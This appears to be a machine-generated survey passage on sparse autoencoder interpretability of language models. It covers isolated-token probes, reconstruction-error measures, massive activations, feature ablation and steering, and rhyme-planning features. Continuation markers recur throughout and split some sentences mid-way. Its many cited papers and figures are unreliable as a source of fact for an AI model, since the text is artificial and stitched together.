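A vocabulary scan includes every token once, however rare it is. The activation examples that Liu and colleagues took from Neuronpedia come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, so a token that occurs once in 10 million would probably be absent. In an early trial, Liu and colleagues scanned the vocabulary with six short templates and found a layer-6 feature that responds to "endforeach", a keyword in some programming languages. That token activated the feature most strongly in five of the templates and second most strongly in the sixth, but it didn't appear in Neuronpedia's examples for the feature.

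Because a scan treats all tokens equally, however, it can show what is able to activate a feature without showing what usually does. For example, the layer-18 feature is active mostly on "the" in text, but the agent's most specific description of it was about Italian words such as "nel" and "nella". The description scored perfectly because every prompt that matched it activated the feature and no near miss did. The tests only covered the description's own claims, so leaving out "the" didn't lower its score.

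For a single feature, the agent's scans processed an average of about 595,000 token positions, 87% fewer than Neuronpedia's sample of text. But for 100 features, the scans processed 8.8 million positions in total, 86% more than the text sample, which serves all the features at once. Only five features caused the increase, because the agent ran 29 further scans for them and did not reuse the results for the other features.

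The number of token positions to process matters little to someone studying one word. An isolated-token probe takes two positions, while a pre-target reading with 300 target sentences and 300 controls, each 20 tokens long, takes 12,000. Neuronpedia's sample is almost 400 times larger than those 12,000 positions. The isolated-token probe mainly saves the researcher's time, because it needs no sentences, no probability filter and no control sentences that match the target sentences in everything but the prediction.

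A template lets a researcher change one token and keep everything else the same, so any difference in a feature must come from that token. Running text rarely allows this. Single-token scans also pick up a good deal of meaning. *Bag of Dims*, which uses no autoencoder, stores the vector that each vocabulary token produces without context and looks only at the sign of each number in it. By counting matching signs, it detects 175 categories of meaning with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, which means that a random member of a category outscores a random non-member 97–99% of the time.

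Liu and colleagues compared descriptions of the same 100 features based on lone tokens with descriptions based on examples from text. They scored each description by the share of matching prompts that activated the feature and by the share of near misses that did not.

| Starting evidence | Matching prompts, first draft | Near misses, first draft | Matching prompts, final | Near misses, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
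| Examples from text | 83.8% | 80.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Lone tokens | 68.2% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 92.6% |

The first descriptions drafted from lone tokens were clearly worse at predicting what activates a feature, and revision closed only about half of that gap. They were nearly as good at predicting what doesn't activate it, and slightly better after revision. This is roughly the effect we would expect from missing context, since a description based on lone tokens tends to name real triggers but make mistakes about when they activate the feature.

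**Catching wrong labels.** Tests with individual tokens can also show that a feature is simpler than its name suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* starts with the 100 features that best separate worked reasoning from general text in each combination of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, it finds the tokens with the highest average activation and inserts a few of them into text that contains no reasoning. If small effects count, 45–90% of the features responded. The size of the effect varied a good deal between models. These are the results at layer 22 of two Gemma 3 models, with features chosen on a set of hard maths problems:

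| Effect of the inserted tokens | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 63 | 23 |
| Medium | 9 | 6 |
| Small | 18 | 16 |
| Negligible | 10 | 55 |

A researcher who labelled the smaller model's features by comparing reasoning with other text would have mislabelled most of them, and could have discovered this by inserting a few words.

This supports the use of simple token tests, but it is weaker evidence for the isolated-token probe because the inserted tokens still had ordinary text around them. Some insertions were phrases of two or three tokens, or included the words that usually come before the token, and each feature's result is the best of several attempts. A feature could pass on "Let me think" and still not respond to "think" alone.

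Many of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens depend on stock phrases. A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of them, which often showed that the trigger was an opening of three or four tokens, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". A scan that uses a few short phrases as templates may recover many of these features, which a scan of single words misses, with little extra compute.

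## What position and context show: when an input resembles the autoencoder's training data

When people feed GPT-2 single tokens, about a quarter of the features at layer 8 don't activate. A common explanation is that an autoencoder only works properly on vectors like those it trained on, which the model produces mid-sentence but not for isolated words.

A start token followed by one word resembles the autoencoder's training data, and autoencoders generally rebuild the word's vector well, but that vector holds little besides the word. If the word has nothing in front of it, not even a start token, its vector is abnormal in several models. Vectors from mid-sentence usually resemble the training data too, but they may not when the text is longer than the training texts or of another kind.

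### What an autoencoder trains on

Researchers build the autoencoder's training data by running the language model over a large body of text, saving the vector at each position of one layer and shuffling the vectors. Each vector is then a separate example. According to *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), standard training gives equal weight to every position that isn't padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length.

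Whether an input resembles an autoencoder's training data depends on the choice of text, its length and the tokens left out. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text like that used to train the first Gemma models. The training data excludes the vectors at start tokens, end tokens and padding, but includes the vector at the word after a start token.

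Training texts vary widely in length. Gao and colleagues cut theirs to 64 tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm cut theirs to 256. The first ten positions make up 16% of a 64-token text but only 1% of a 1,024-token text, so most training examples come from later positions in either case.

The autoencoder's training examples also contain predictions. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that much of a token's vector has to encode the token's place in the context and what comes next. A pre-target reading is meant to find the information about what comes next, which the autoencoder has had to reconstruct throughout its training.

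### Three measures of fit

The first measure is normalised error, also called the fraction of variance unexplained:

normalised error = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the model's vector, x̂ the reconstruction and x̄ the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. An autoencoder that always returned the average vector would score 1, and a worse one can score above 1.

Suppose four positions have the vectors (0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the autoencoder rebuilds each at half its size. The average vector is (0, 0). Every squared error is 1 and every squared distance from the average is 4, so the normalised error is 0.25.

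If we add a fifth position with the vector (100, 0) and the autoencoder rebuilds it exactly, the average moves to (20, 0). The squared errors still add up to 4, but the squared distances from the average add up to 8,016 instead of 16. The normalised error falls to 0.0005, although the autoencoder rebuilds the first four vectors no better than before.

This happens in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. But the autoencoders fail to explain 33% of the variance outside the single dominant direction, which the paper calls the content error.

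Papers also define normalised error differently. Dooms and Wilhelm divide the length of the error by the length of the vector, without squaring either. Each of the first four vectors above would then score 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The second measure is the number of active features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 on simple stories without typos, then put a typo in every word. The number of different features active over a passage rose by nearly 30%. They combine the error and the active features into one score:

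score = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

In this formula, s is the median error in training, z_i is the activation of feature i and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on half of all examples adds nothing, while one active on one in 10,000 adds about 9.2 per unit of activation, so rare features raise the score most.

The third measure, added prediction loss, is how much worse the model predicts the text when researchers replace its vector with the reconstruction. If the probability of the actual next token falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the added loss is ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. Unlike the other two measures, this one tests whether the part that the autoencoder missed affects the model's predictions.

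### A word with nothing in front of it

In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that GPT-2 Small's residual stream vectors are more than ten times as long at the first position as elsewhere, except in the early layers and the last one. Their autoencoders reconstructed the first-position vectors with very low normalised error, but putting the reconstructions into the model raised its prediction loss more at that position than at others.

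They suggest that the large vector is mainly used by attention at later tokens. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant to a position, its attention has to go somewhere, and it tends to go to the first position. Gao and colleagues also found a feature for the first position, where its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. A value that steady can hardly depend on which token is there. If you fed GPT-2 "honey" or "flour" alone, this feature would probably be near the top of the list for either word.

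Delisle and Tan's November 2026 paper shows how massive activations, which are large values in a few of a vector's numbers at a few positions, affect an autoencoder. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values cause 70–99.9% of the variance to lie along one direction. Their autoencoders allow 64 active features per token. At positions with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of those features are at least slightly aligned with that direction, which leaves about one to represent everything else, including the word.

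The 63 features aren't stable either. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, it rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt predictions most had no match in another run. A list of features for a bare word could therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's training run.

Leaving the large vectors out of training causes a different problem. Delisle and Tan trained an autoencoder for GPT-2 only on vectors up to ten times the median length. On ordinary tokens, it did about as well as the standard version. Over all tokens, its normalised error was 3.5, compared with 0.004 for the standard version, so it did far worse than if it had always returned the average vector. Such an autoencoder will still list features for a bare word, but the list has little to do with the model's vector.

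How far the first position is to blame depends on the model. The next table gives the share of variance along the dominant direction, measured in texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | Start token added | All positions | Without first position and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 76.5% | 14.9% |
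| Gemma-2-2B | No | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, only the first word has a very large vector, whichever word it is. In Llama, the start token normally comes first, and the words after it have ordinary vectors. Without a start token, very large vectors also appear later in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, the large vector appears to be tied to the start token itself rather than to the first position, so a word given without that token may not have an especially long vector. Pythia and Qwen have large vectors beyond the first position, which matters for mid-sentence readings too.

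An isolated-token probe should put a start token before the word, unless the model was trained without one. In GPT-2 and Gemma models, a word's vector after a start token is much more similar to that word's vectors in running text than its bare vector is. Even the vector of a fixed, unrelated word after a start token is a closer match than the bare vector. Putting an arbitrary token before the word also helps, so much of the gain comes from moving the word out of first position, although in Gemma a start token works best. The bare vector is a poor match in Gemma too, which suggests that an oversized vector isn't the only problem.

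### A start token and one word

Dooms and Wilhelm argue that this input, a start token followed by a single word, is if anything too common in training. Each text that begins with a start token supplies one example, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows only 50,257 different vectors at that position. One position later, there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, and after a few more tokens, an exact repeat is very unlikely unless the text is a stock phrase. Because training minimises squared error over all examples, it favours the inputs that recur most, which are the shortest ones.

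How often a word directly follows the start token in training depends on how common the word is. Dooms and Wilhelm trained their GPT-2 autoencoders on roughly 300 million tokens, split into about 1.2 million texts of 256 tokens each. If the texts begin at random points, a token that makes up 1% of all text will follow the start token about 12,000 times, always with the same vector. A word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, as "honey" might, will follow it about 12 times. The same word will occur nearly 3,000 times later in the texts, with a different vector almost every time.

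Their measurements are consistent with this. In layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2, the more common a token was, the more accurately Bloom's autoencoders rebuilt its vector after a start token, and the fewer features they used. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens. So it is fair to say that the autoencoders rebuild common words well when they are fed in alone, but this is less true of rare words, which are often the ones someone wants to study.

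A word's vector when the model reads it alone also resembles its vectors in sentences. For many prompts, Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the last token with the vector of every vocabulary token run alone. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical spelling of it. This held in every layer and model they tried, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Small, they also found that running only the last three tokens of a text usually gives a vector close to the one from the full text.

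These comparisons use cosine similarity, which can be high even when two vectors differ in the small part that makes "honey" a likelier next word than "flour". They show that a lone word resembles the autoencoder's training data, but something important could still be missing.

**Error by position.** Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error at each position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, excluding start tokens. The error is close to zero on the first tokens, rises rapidly over the next few, then rises more slowly until it levels off. Gao and colleagues had already found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct in GPT-2, and suggested that the vectors at those positions contain more features.

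Results for the separate parts of each layer support that explanation. For autoencoders on the attention output, error rises with position and is nearly flat after 100 tokens. For those on the feed-forward output, it peaks at about the tenth token and then falls slightly. Attention has more earlier text to draw on as the text grows, while Lieberum and colleagues think the feed-forward part does mostly local work, such as recognising short phrases.

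A low error on the first tokens can thus mean that the autoencoder had few features to reconstruct. Suppose every feature present in a vector adds 0.1 to the squared error. If "honey" after a start token contains 3 features, its error is 0.3. If "into" in "Bees turn nectar into" contains 40, its error is 4. The error at "into" is more than ten times larger, but only the reading there can contain the feature "say honey".

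The error curve probably also exaggerates how well the autoencoder fits vectors at early positions. It shows raw reconstruction error, and vectors near the start of a text may have less variance to explain because they have less preceding context to make them differ. Dividing the error at each position by the variance there would be a fairer test. Added prediction loss also seems slightly lower on the first few tokens, though Lieberum and colleagues found that measurement very noisy.

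At least for common words, missing context is the more likely reason that features don't activate on lone tokens. A poor fit between the autoencoder and the input is unlikely to be the cause.

### How many tokens a feature needs

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) provide some indirect evidence on this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They measured how reliably a feature responds to texts like those that activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating examples, asked it to write similar texts with the target tokens marked, and counted how often the feature responded to the new texts.

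Most features had high sensitivity. The average was 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. Some of the failures came from texts in which the target appeared very early, so Tian and colleagues counted the tokens before it. About 30% of the texts had five or fewer, and 1.5% had none. Failures were more common after these short openings, but most of the texts still activated the feature.

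They also examined eight features that seemed easy to interpret but never responded to the new texts. They suspect that three of these features didn't respond because the texts began with the words meant to activate them.

The main finding needs a large qualification, because Tian and colleagues had already removed many features that depend on longer contexts. They cut every example to the ten tokens on either side of the activating token, and kept a feature only if at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it. With 15 examples, two failures exclude a feature. A feature that rarely depends on more than ten earlier tokens will often activate with only five. The filter removed 51% of the features in the Gemma Scope autoencoders with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

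The excluded features are probably the ones an isolated-token probe is most likely to miss. In a second collection of 112 smaller autoencoders, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the filter and 0.98 after it. Those averages imply that the excluded features responded to only about 55% of the new texts, so the success rate after short openings can't be applied to all features. The 55% figure doesn't measure how much context matters, because some features may fail for unrelated reasons, such as absorption by narrower features.

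### When mid-sentence inputs don't fit

Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders, which were trained on passages of 128 tokens, are the clearest case of failure on longer contexts. Up to 128 tokens, their error and number of active features follow reasonable trends. Beyond that, both rise steeply, especially in the early layers, and the reconstructions harm the model's predictions more. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and the vectors for later positions never occurred in the autoencoders' training data. That probably explains most of the failure in the very earliest layers, but less of it in later ones.

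With GPT-2, a target word 600 tokens into a document is therefore a poor choice for these autoencoders, even if the sentence around it is natural. Cutting the document so that the target falls within the first 128 tokens avoids the problem, but it changes the model's prediction if that prediction relied on the text that was cut.

Comparisons of error across lengths can mislead, however. Delisle and Tan tested a published autoencoder for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on chunks of different lengths:

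| Chunk length | Normalised error | Content error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 tokens | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 tokens | 0.119 | 0.178 |

As chunks get longer, the normalised error rises fivefold, while the error outside the dominant direction falls slightly. Short chunks contain a higher proportion of very large, easily rebuilt vectors, which lower the normalised error, as in the worked example. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that the autoencoder fails on long texts.

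*AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens has nearly constant quality across positions, with all its measures varying by less than 5%. The result suggests that training on longer texts prevents the problem, but those positions all lie within the training length, so it doesn't show how the autoencoder would do beyond 1,024 tokens.

**Oversized vectors in mid-text.** Massive activations can occur beyond the first position, as they do in Pythia and Qwen, and they tend to fall on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as full stops and commas. Pre-target readings are often taken at these tokens too. Oversized vectors are easy to detect by comparing a vector's length with the median length in ordinary text. Delisle and Tan applied cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median to Qwen3-8B. In an early and a middle layer, each cut-off removed the same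 0.8% or so of vectors, so the choice makes little difference there. At layer 30, near the top, the highest cut-off changed the result.

Lieberum and colleagues compared added loss on different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of texts. Their autoencoders did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, probably, they suspect, because the training text was mostly English. Finding the features behind a French word would therefore be harder, even in ordinary French sentences.

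Moving from a base model to its chat version seems to matter less. On replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders trained on the base model added almost as little loss as those trained on the chat model. The markers that open the user's turn are an exception. Their vectors are much larger than those of other tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues left them out when training autoencoders for the chat model.

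Unusual text can affect the model as well as the autoencoder. In Suresh and colleagues' tests, adding typos to 5% of the words in exam questions reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features at layer 19 increased with more typos. Some of the extra features may accurately reflect a model that has processed the question incorrectly. A high count is therefore a reason to look at the sentence again, but it doesn't prove that the autoencoder has failed.

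Even when the fit is good, features found in one kind of text may not be the right ones for another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for Gemma Scope features that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They chose features using SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, and the best reached about 80% accuracy there. On other datasets, the same features ranged from good to poor. At layer 20, other features worked well on some of the datasets where the chosen ones failed, so the autoencoder had learned useful features that the search on SQuAD missed.

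Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's vectors also transferred unevenly, so the autoencoder isn't solely responsible. The more likely cause is that the search used only one kind of example. If the model is read just before "honey" only in sentences from recipes, the search could find features for honey as an ingredient and miss those that predict the word in text about bees.

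## What interventions show: whether the features found make the model say the word

A feature that is active just before a word may play no part in producing it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* describes two ways training creates such features. Later tokens can attend to earlier positions, so training can make a position store information that only later tokens need, which the paper calls pre-caching. A model also applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position can appear at others where it doesn't. Both effects occurred in a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented squares that made no difference to the next move, and the training signal from predicting that move contributed nothing measurable to those representations.

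Activations and contrast scores can't show whether a feature raises the word's probability. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature and see how the prediction changes.

### Removing a feature just before the word

The most direct test is an ablation at the position before the target word. If x is the vector there, z_j the feature's activation and w_j its decoder row, the researcher passes on

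x′ = x − z_j w_j

and measures

effect_j = (target's logit with x) − (target's logit with x′)

Subtracting one feature's contribution leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. Replacing the vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction would add reconstruction errors to the measured effect. Because the later layers run on the changed vector, the measured effect also includes the feature's indirect effects through those layers, which the direct logit contribution calculated from the weights leaves out.

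As with direct contributions, comparing "honey" with a second word such as "flour" shows whether the effect is specific to the target. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make this kind of comparison with verbs. After "The parents", for example, they subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are".

The test also needs a control feature, because removing any strong feature can disturb the output. In 303 ablations on Pythia-410M, a small open model, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.896 between a feature's activation and the change in the whole next-token distribution. Birardi found a correlation of almost zero for transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that this relation doesn't hold everywhere, but matching the control is easy.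 The control should come from the same layer as the tested feature, be active at the same position, and have a similar activation and a decoder row of similar length.

Here is how the test might come out at the end of "Bees turn nectar into", again with invented numbers:

| Feature set to zero | Activation | Change in "honey" logit | Change in "flour" logit | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
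| say honey | 6 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| a noun comes next | 9 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| bees and beekeeping | 5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| control | 6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Removing the noun feature lowers the logit of "honey" the most, but it lowers the logit of "flour" just as much. Removing the bee feature has little more effect than the control, so in this sentence its activation mainly reflects the topic.

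Zero is a neutral value for "say honey", since that feature is inactive almost everywhere. But a feature like "a noun comes next" may be active at about 9 before every noun, and setting it to zero there could give the later layers a vector unlike any they usually receive. In their main tests, Arora and colleagues instead replace activations with their average over a dataset. If the noun feature's average before nouns is 9, this would leave it almost unchanged.

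A small effect from removing a feature doesn't show that the feature plays no part in producing the word, because other features may make up for its loss, as they seemed to in Llama-3.1-8B. Results also vary with the choice of autoencoder, even within one model. In Gemma-3-1B, Cho and colleagues found that the token roughly kept its rank after 91% of ablations with one set of autoencoders and 68% with another. Removing all the candidate features for a word together would help to detect features that make up for one another.

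Effects on content words also tend to be small. Across six models, removing a feature tied to a content noun lowered the noun's logit by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.22 for function words and 0.52 for numbers. Just 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. But many of the measurements in these averages were probably taken at the noun itself, after the model had already predicted it.

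Liu and Deng's ablations produced much larger changes and are closer to a test at the position just before the word. However, they track the token at the top of each feature's prediction list, which may not be the next word in the text.

### Strengthening a feature in a neutral text

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature in a particular sentence. A researcher can also strengthen the feature in a text that doesn't call for the word, to test whether it can make the model say the word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* bases the output score mentioned earlier on this second test.

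Both of the paper's scores start from a list L of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder row. The input score uses between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly. It takes the token with the highest activation in each sentence and calculates

S_in = (top-activating tokens that are in L) / (all top-activating tokens)

For the output score, suppose we want a feature that makes the model produce "apple". We run the model on "In my experience," and strengthen a candidate feature by ten times the highest activation of any feature in that text. We then find the token from L that the model now ranks highest, which should be some form of "apple" if the candidate is a good one. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

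P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P with the feature strengthened − P without it

The rank makes almost no difference to the output score. A token at rank r can't have a probability above 1/r. In Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets falls below 0.99 only after rank 2,560, where the probability is at most 0.0004. So the output score is nearly the probability of one token after a strong push. The push can also far exceed the feature's natural activation. If the highest activation in the neutral text is 40, the researcher adds 400 to a feature that may never exceed 10 in ordinary text.

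Two features in Gemma-2-2B show the difference between the input and output scores. One in layer 8 has five spellings of "primary" at the top of its list and is most active on that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When this feature was moderately strengthened, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher. When it was strongly strengthened, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 has five forms of "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When that feature was strengthened, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

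Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. The researchers sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and most had one score close to zero. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and features in the layers between scored low on both.

The few features that score high on both often promote the word that usually follows the one they are active on. One feature in layer 18 is active on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its token list, but strengthening it made the model write "lenses". Its output score of 0.22 comes from "lenses", which is lower on the same list. Another feature, for "long", produces "term". Anyone looking for the features behind a target word should therefore check which token on the list produced the score.

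The input score also relies on Gemma's tied embeddings. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, such as Llama-3.1-8B, a feature that activates on "primary" could have an input score near zero.

To test whether the output score picks out useful features, the researchers generated 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counted the tokens from L. The average over all features was 0.5–0.6 per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to 1.1–1.4, while random selections of the same size made no real difference. Part of the gain comes from choosing later layers, where features averaged about 0.8 before filtering. The test is also partly circular, because the score and the count use the same list of tokens.

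AxBench, a benchmark for steering, gives more independent evidence. It pairs features with concepts, and a language model rates the generated text for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. These are the results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
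| The same features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the first row. The filter improved results by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 compared with the paper's own unfiltered rerun. The paper suggests the rerun may have scored higher than the first row because it used different instructions or because the ratings are unstable.

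Later studies have found better ways to choose features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how they change the model's confidence in its tokens, and this ranking beat the output score in all three models tested. Liu and colleagues also report that their agent chooses better features for steering on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the output score as one of several filters, together with labelled posts from online forums. Steering with their features works almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. The output score is therefore a reasonable first filter, although a feature that passes it may contribute nothing in a particular sentence.

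### Two features for green

The hardest features to judge are those that look alike by every usual description. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic, asked a Claude model for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active transcoder features seemed to be about green. Both respond to the word "green", often in computer code, and the tokens they promote most are related to green. They were active on the same prompt token and are in similar middle layers. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

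The two features have different effects because they influence different later features. The one that had no effect connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. The other connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers checked this by asking the model for the hex value of green. Steering against the first feature then changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

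Reading the model just before the word could easily turn up both features, and checking their top predicted tokens wouldn't tell them apart. Even an ablation shows a feature's effect on only one prompt. A researcher who tested only the question about grass would have dismissed the hex-code feature, although it helps the model specify green in another format.

To find out whether downstream connections help in general, Goel and colleagues put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they steered against it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and varied the information it received. The score is

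normalised rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and its top predicted tokens | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The list of connections gives more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 would put the correct feature at an average rank of 2.8. Guessing would give an average rank of 3, and using all the information would give 2.4.

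With only ten groups, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 could come from two of them, because moving the correct feature up one place in a single group of three changes the average by 0.05. The researchers also chose features that were hard to tell apart, which makes the usual descriptions look worse than they would on an ordinary list of candidates. The safest reading is that top predicted tokens can't tell such similar features apart, and that downstream connections may help.

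### Words chosen before the line begins

The tests so far are based on the assumption that the features behind a word are active right before it. In the best-known exception, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model more likely to end the line with "habit", and the earlier words in the line changed too. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives "His hunger was a powerful habit" as an example. The original line contains "like" because the "rabbit" features activated others that prepare for a comparison. The researchers could also replace the planned word by adding a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, and the model then wrote a line that fitted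 the new ending. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases. One of the lines shown as a success ends in "hare", so that figure may be too high. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had not learned the right features for the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

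Maar and colleagues repeated the experiment without an autoencoder on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the model's average vector at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference at a single token. Steering on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in the weakest ones. Steering on the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. So models differ in where they keep the rhyme, and Claude's use of the line break is not typical of smaller models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which used classifiers trained on the model's vectors instead of steering, found that information about the rhyme was much easier to read at the last word and the line break than at the tokens the model generated afterwards.

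In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, carry much of this information forward. Copying only their steered outputs into an unsteered run recovered 59–93% of the effect in four couplets. The feed-forward parts of layers 30 to 39 then turn the information into particular words. So an autoencoder reading layer 20 just before the rhyme might find nothing about it, because the information hasn't arrived yet. But the researchers steered at layer 27, so their experiment couldn't detect any heads that do the same job in earlier layers.

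Planning over shorter distances seems to be more common. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the largest model they analysed continues with "an accountant". At "is", features for "accountant" were already active. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying such features by five often corrected it, while multiplying randomly chosen active features didn't help. When the researchers kept all other features from changing, the effects were much weaker, so the "accountant" features work largely through separate features for "a" and "an".

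Reading the model just before "an" would therefore find "accountant" features that help cause "an". Keeping only features with "an" near the top of their prediction lists would discard these features. Similarly, reading just before "His" in the couplet would find "rabbit" features at the line break, which comes directly before "His".

Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen-3 models usually begin the second line of a couplet with little planning and use the first line's rhyme only near the end. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final word of the second in the larger models, but the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The evidence for planning across a whole line is therefore stronger for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for these models.

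The prediction has to reach the position just before the word by the last layer, but it may have been present at other positions much earlier. In the couplet, the planning features were active only on the line break. Ablating them just before "rabbit" would change nothing, because their activation is already zero there.

### Testing the features that each procedure finds

None of these studies took the top features found by reading the model just before a word, or by feeding it the word alone, and tested them on that same word, so what follows is partly inference.

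Features from a pre-target reading should pass an ablation test more often than features found by feeding the model the word alone. They are active at the position where the model predicts the word, and if the autoencoder is in the last third of the model, many of its features have high output scores. The most likely false positives are topic features, features that help predict later words, and near-duplicates like the hex-code feature for green. Ablation can rule out all of these for a particular sentence, and it takes one extra run per feature and sentence.

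The "primary" feature shows how an isolated-token probe could mislead. The researchers didn't run the word alone, but a feature that is most active on "primary" in so many sentences would probably respond to it without context. The probe would then rank the feature high for "primary", although strengthening it makes the model output "school". Ablating such a feature at the word itself doesn't test whether it helps produce the word, because the model has already made that prediction by then.

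The better test is to check whether the feature is active in the text before the word. If it is inactive at every position there, it can't have contributed to the word in that sentence. If it is active somewhere, the researcher can remove it there and measure the word's logit at the position just before the word.

Some features found by feeding the model the word alone may also make it say the word. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem to represent the planned word whether or not the model is planning. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues added in their poem experiments also responds to the written word in many contexts. Feeding a model "green" or "accountant" alone might therefore find planning features that a reading just before the word would miss because they are no longer active.
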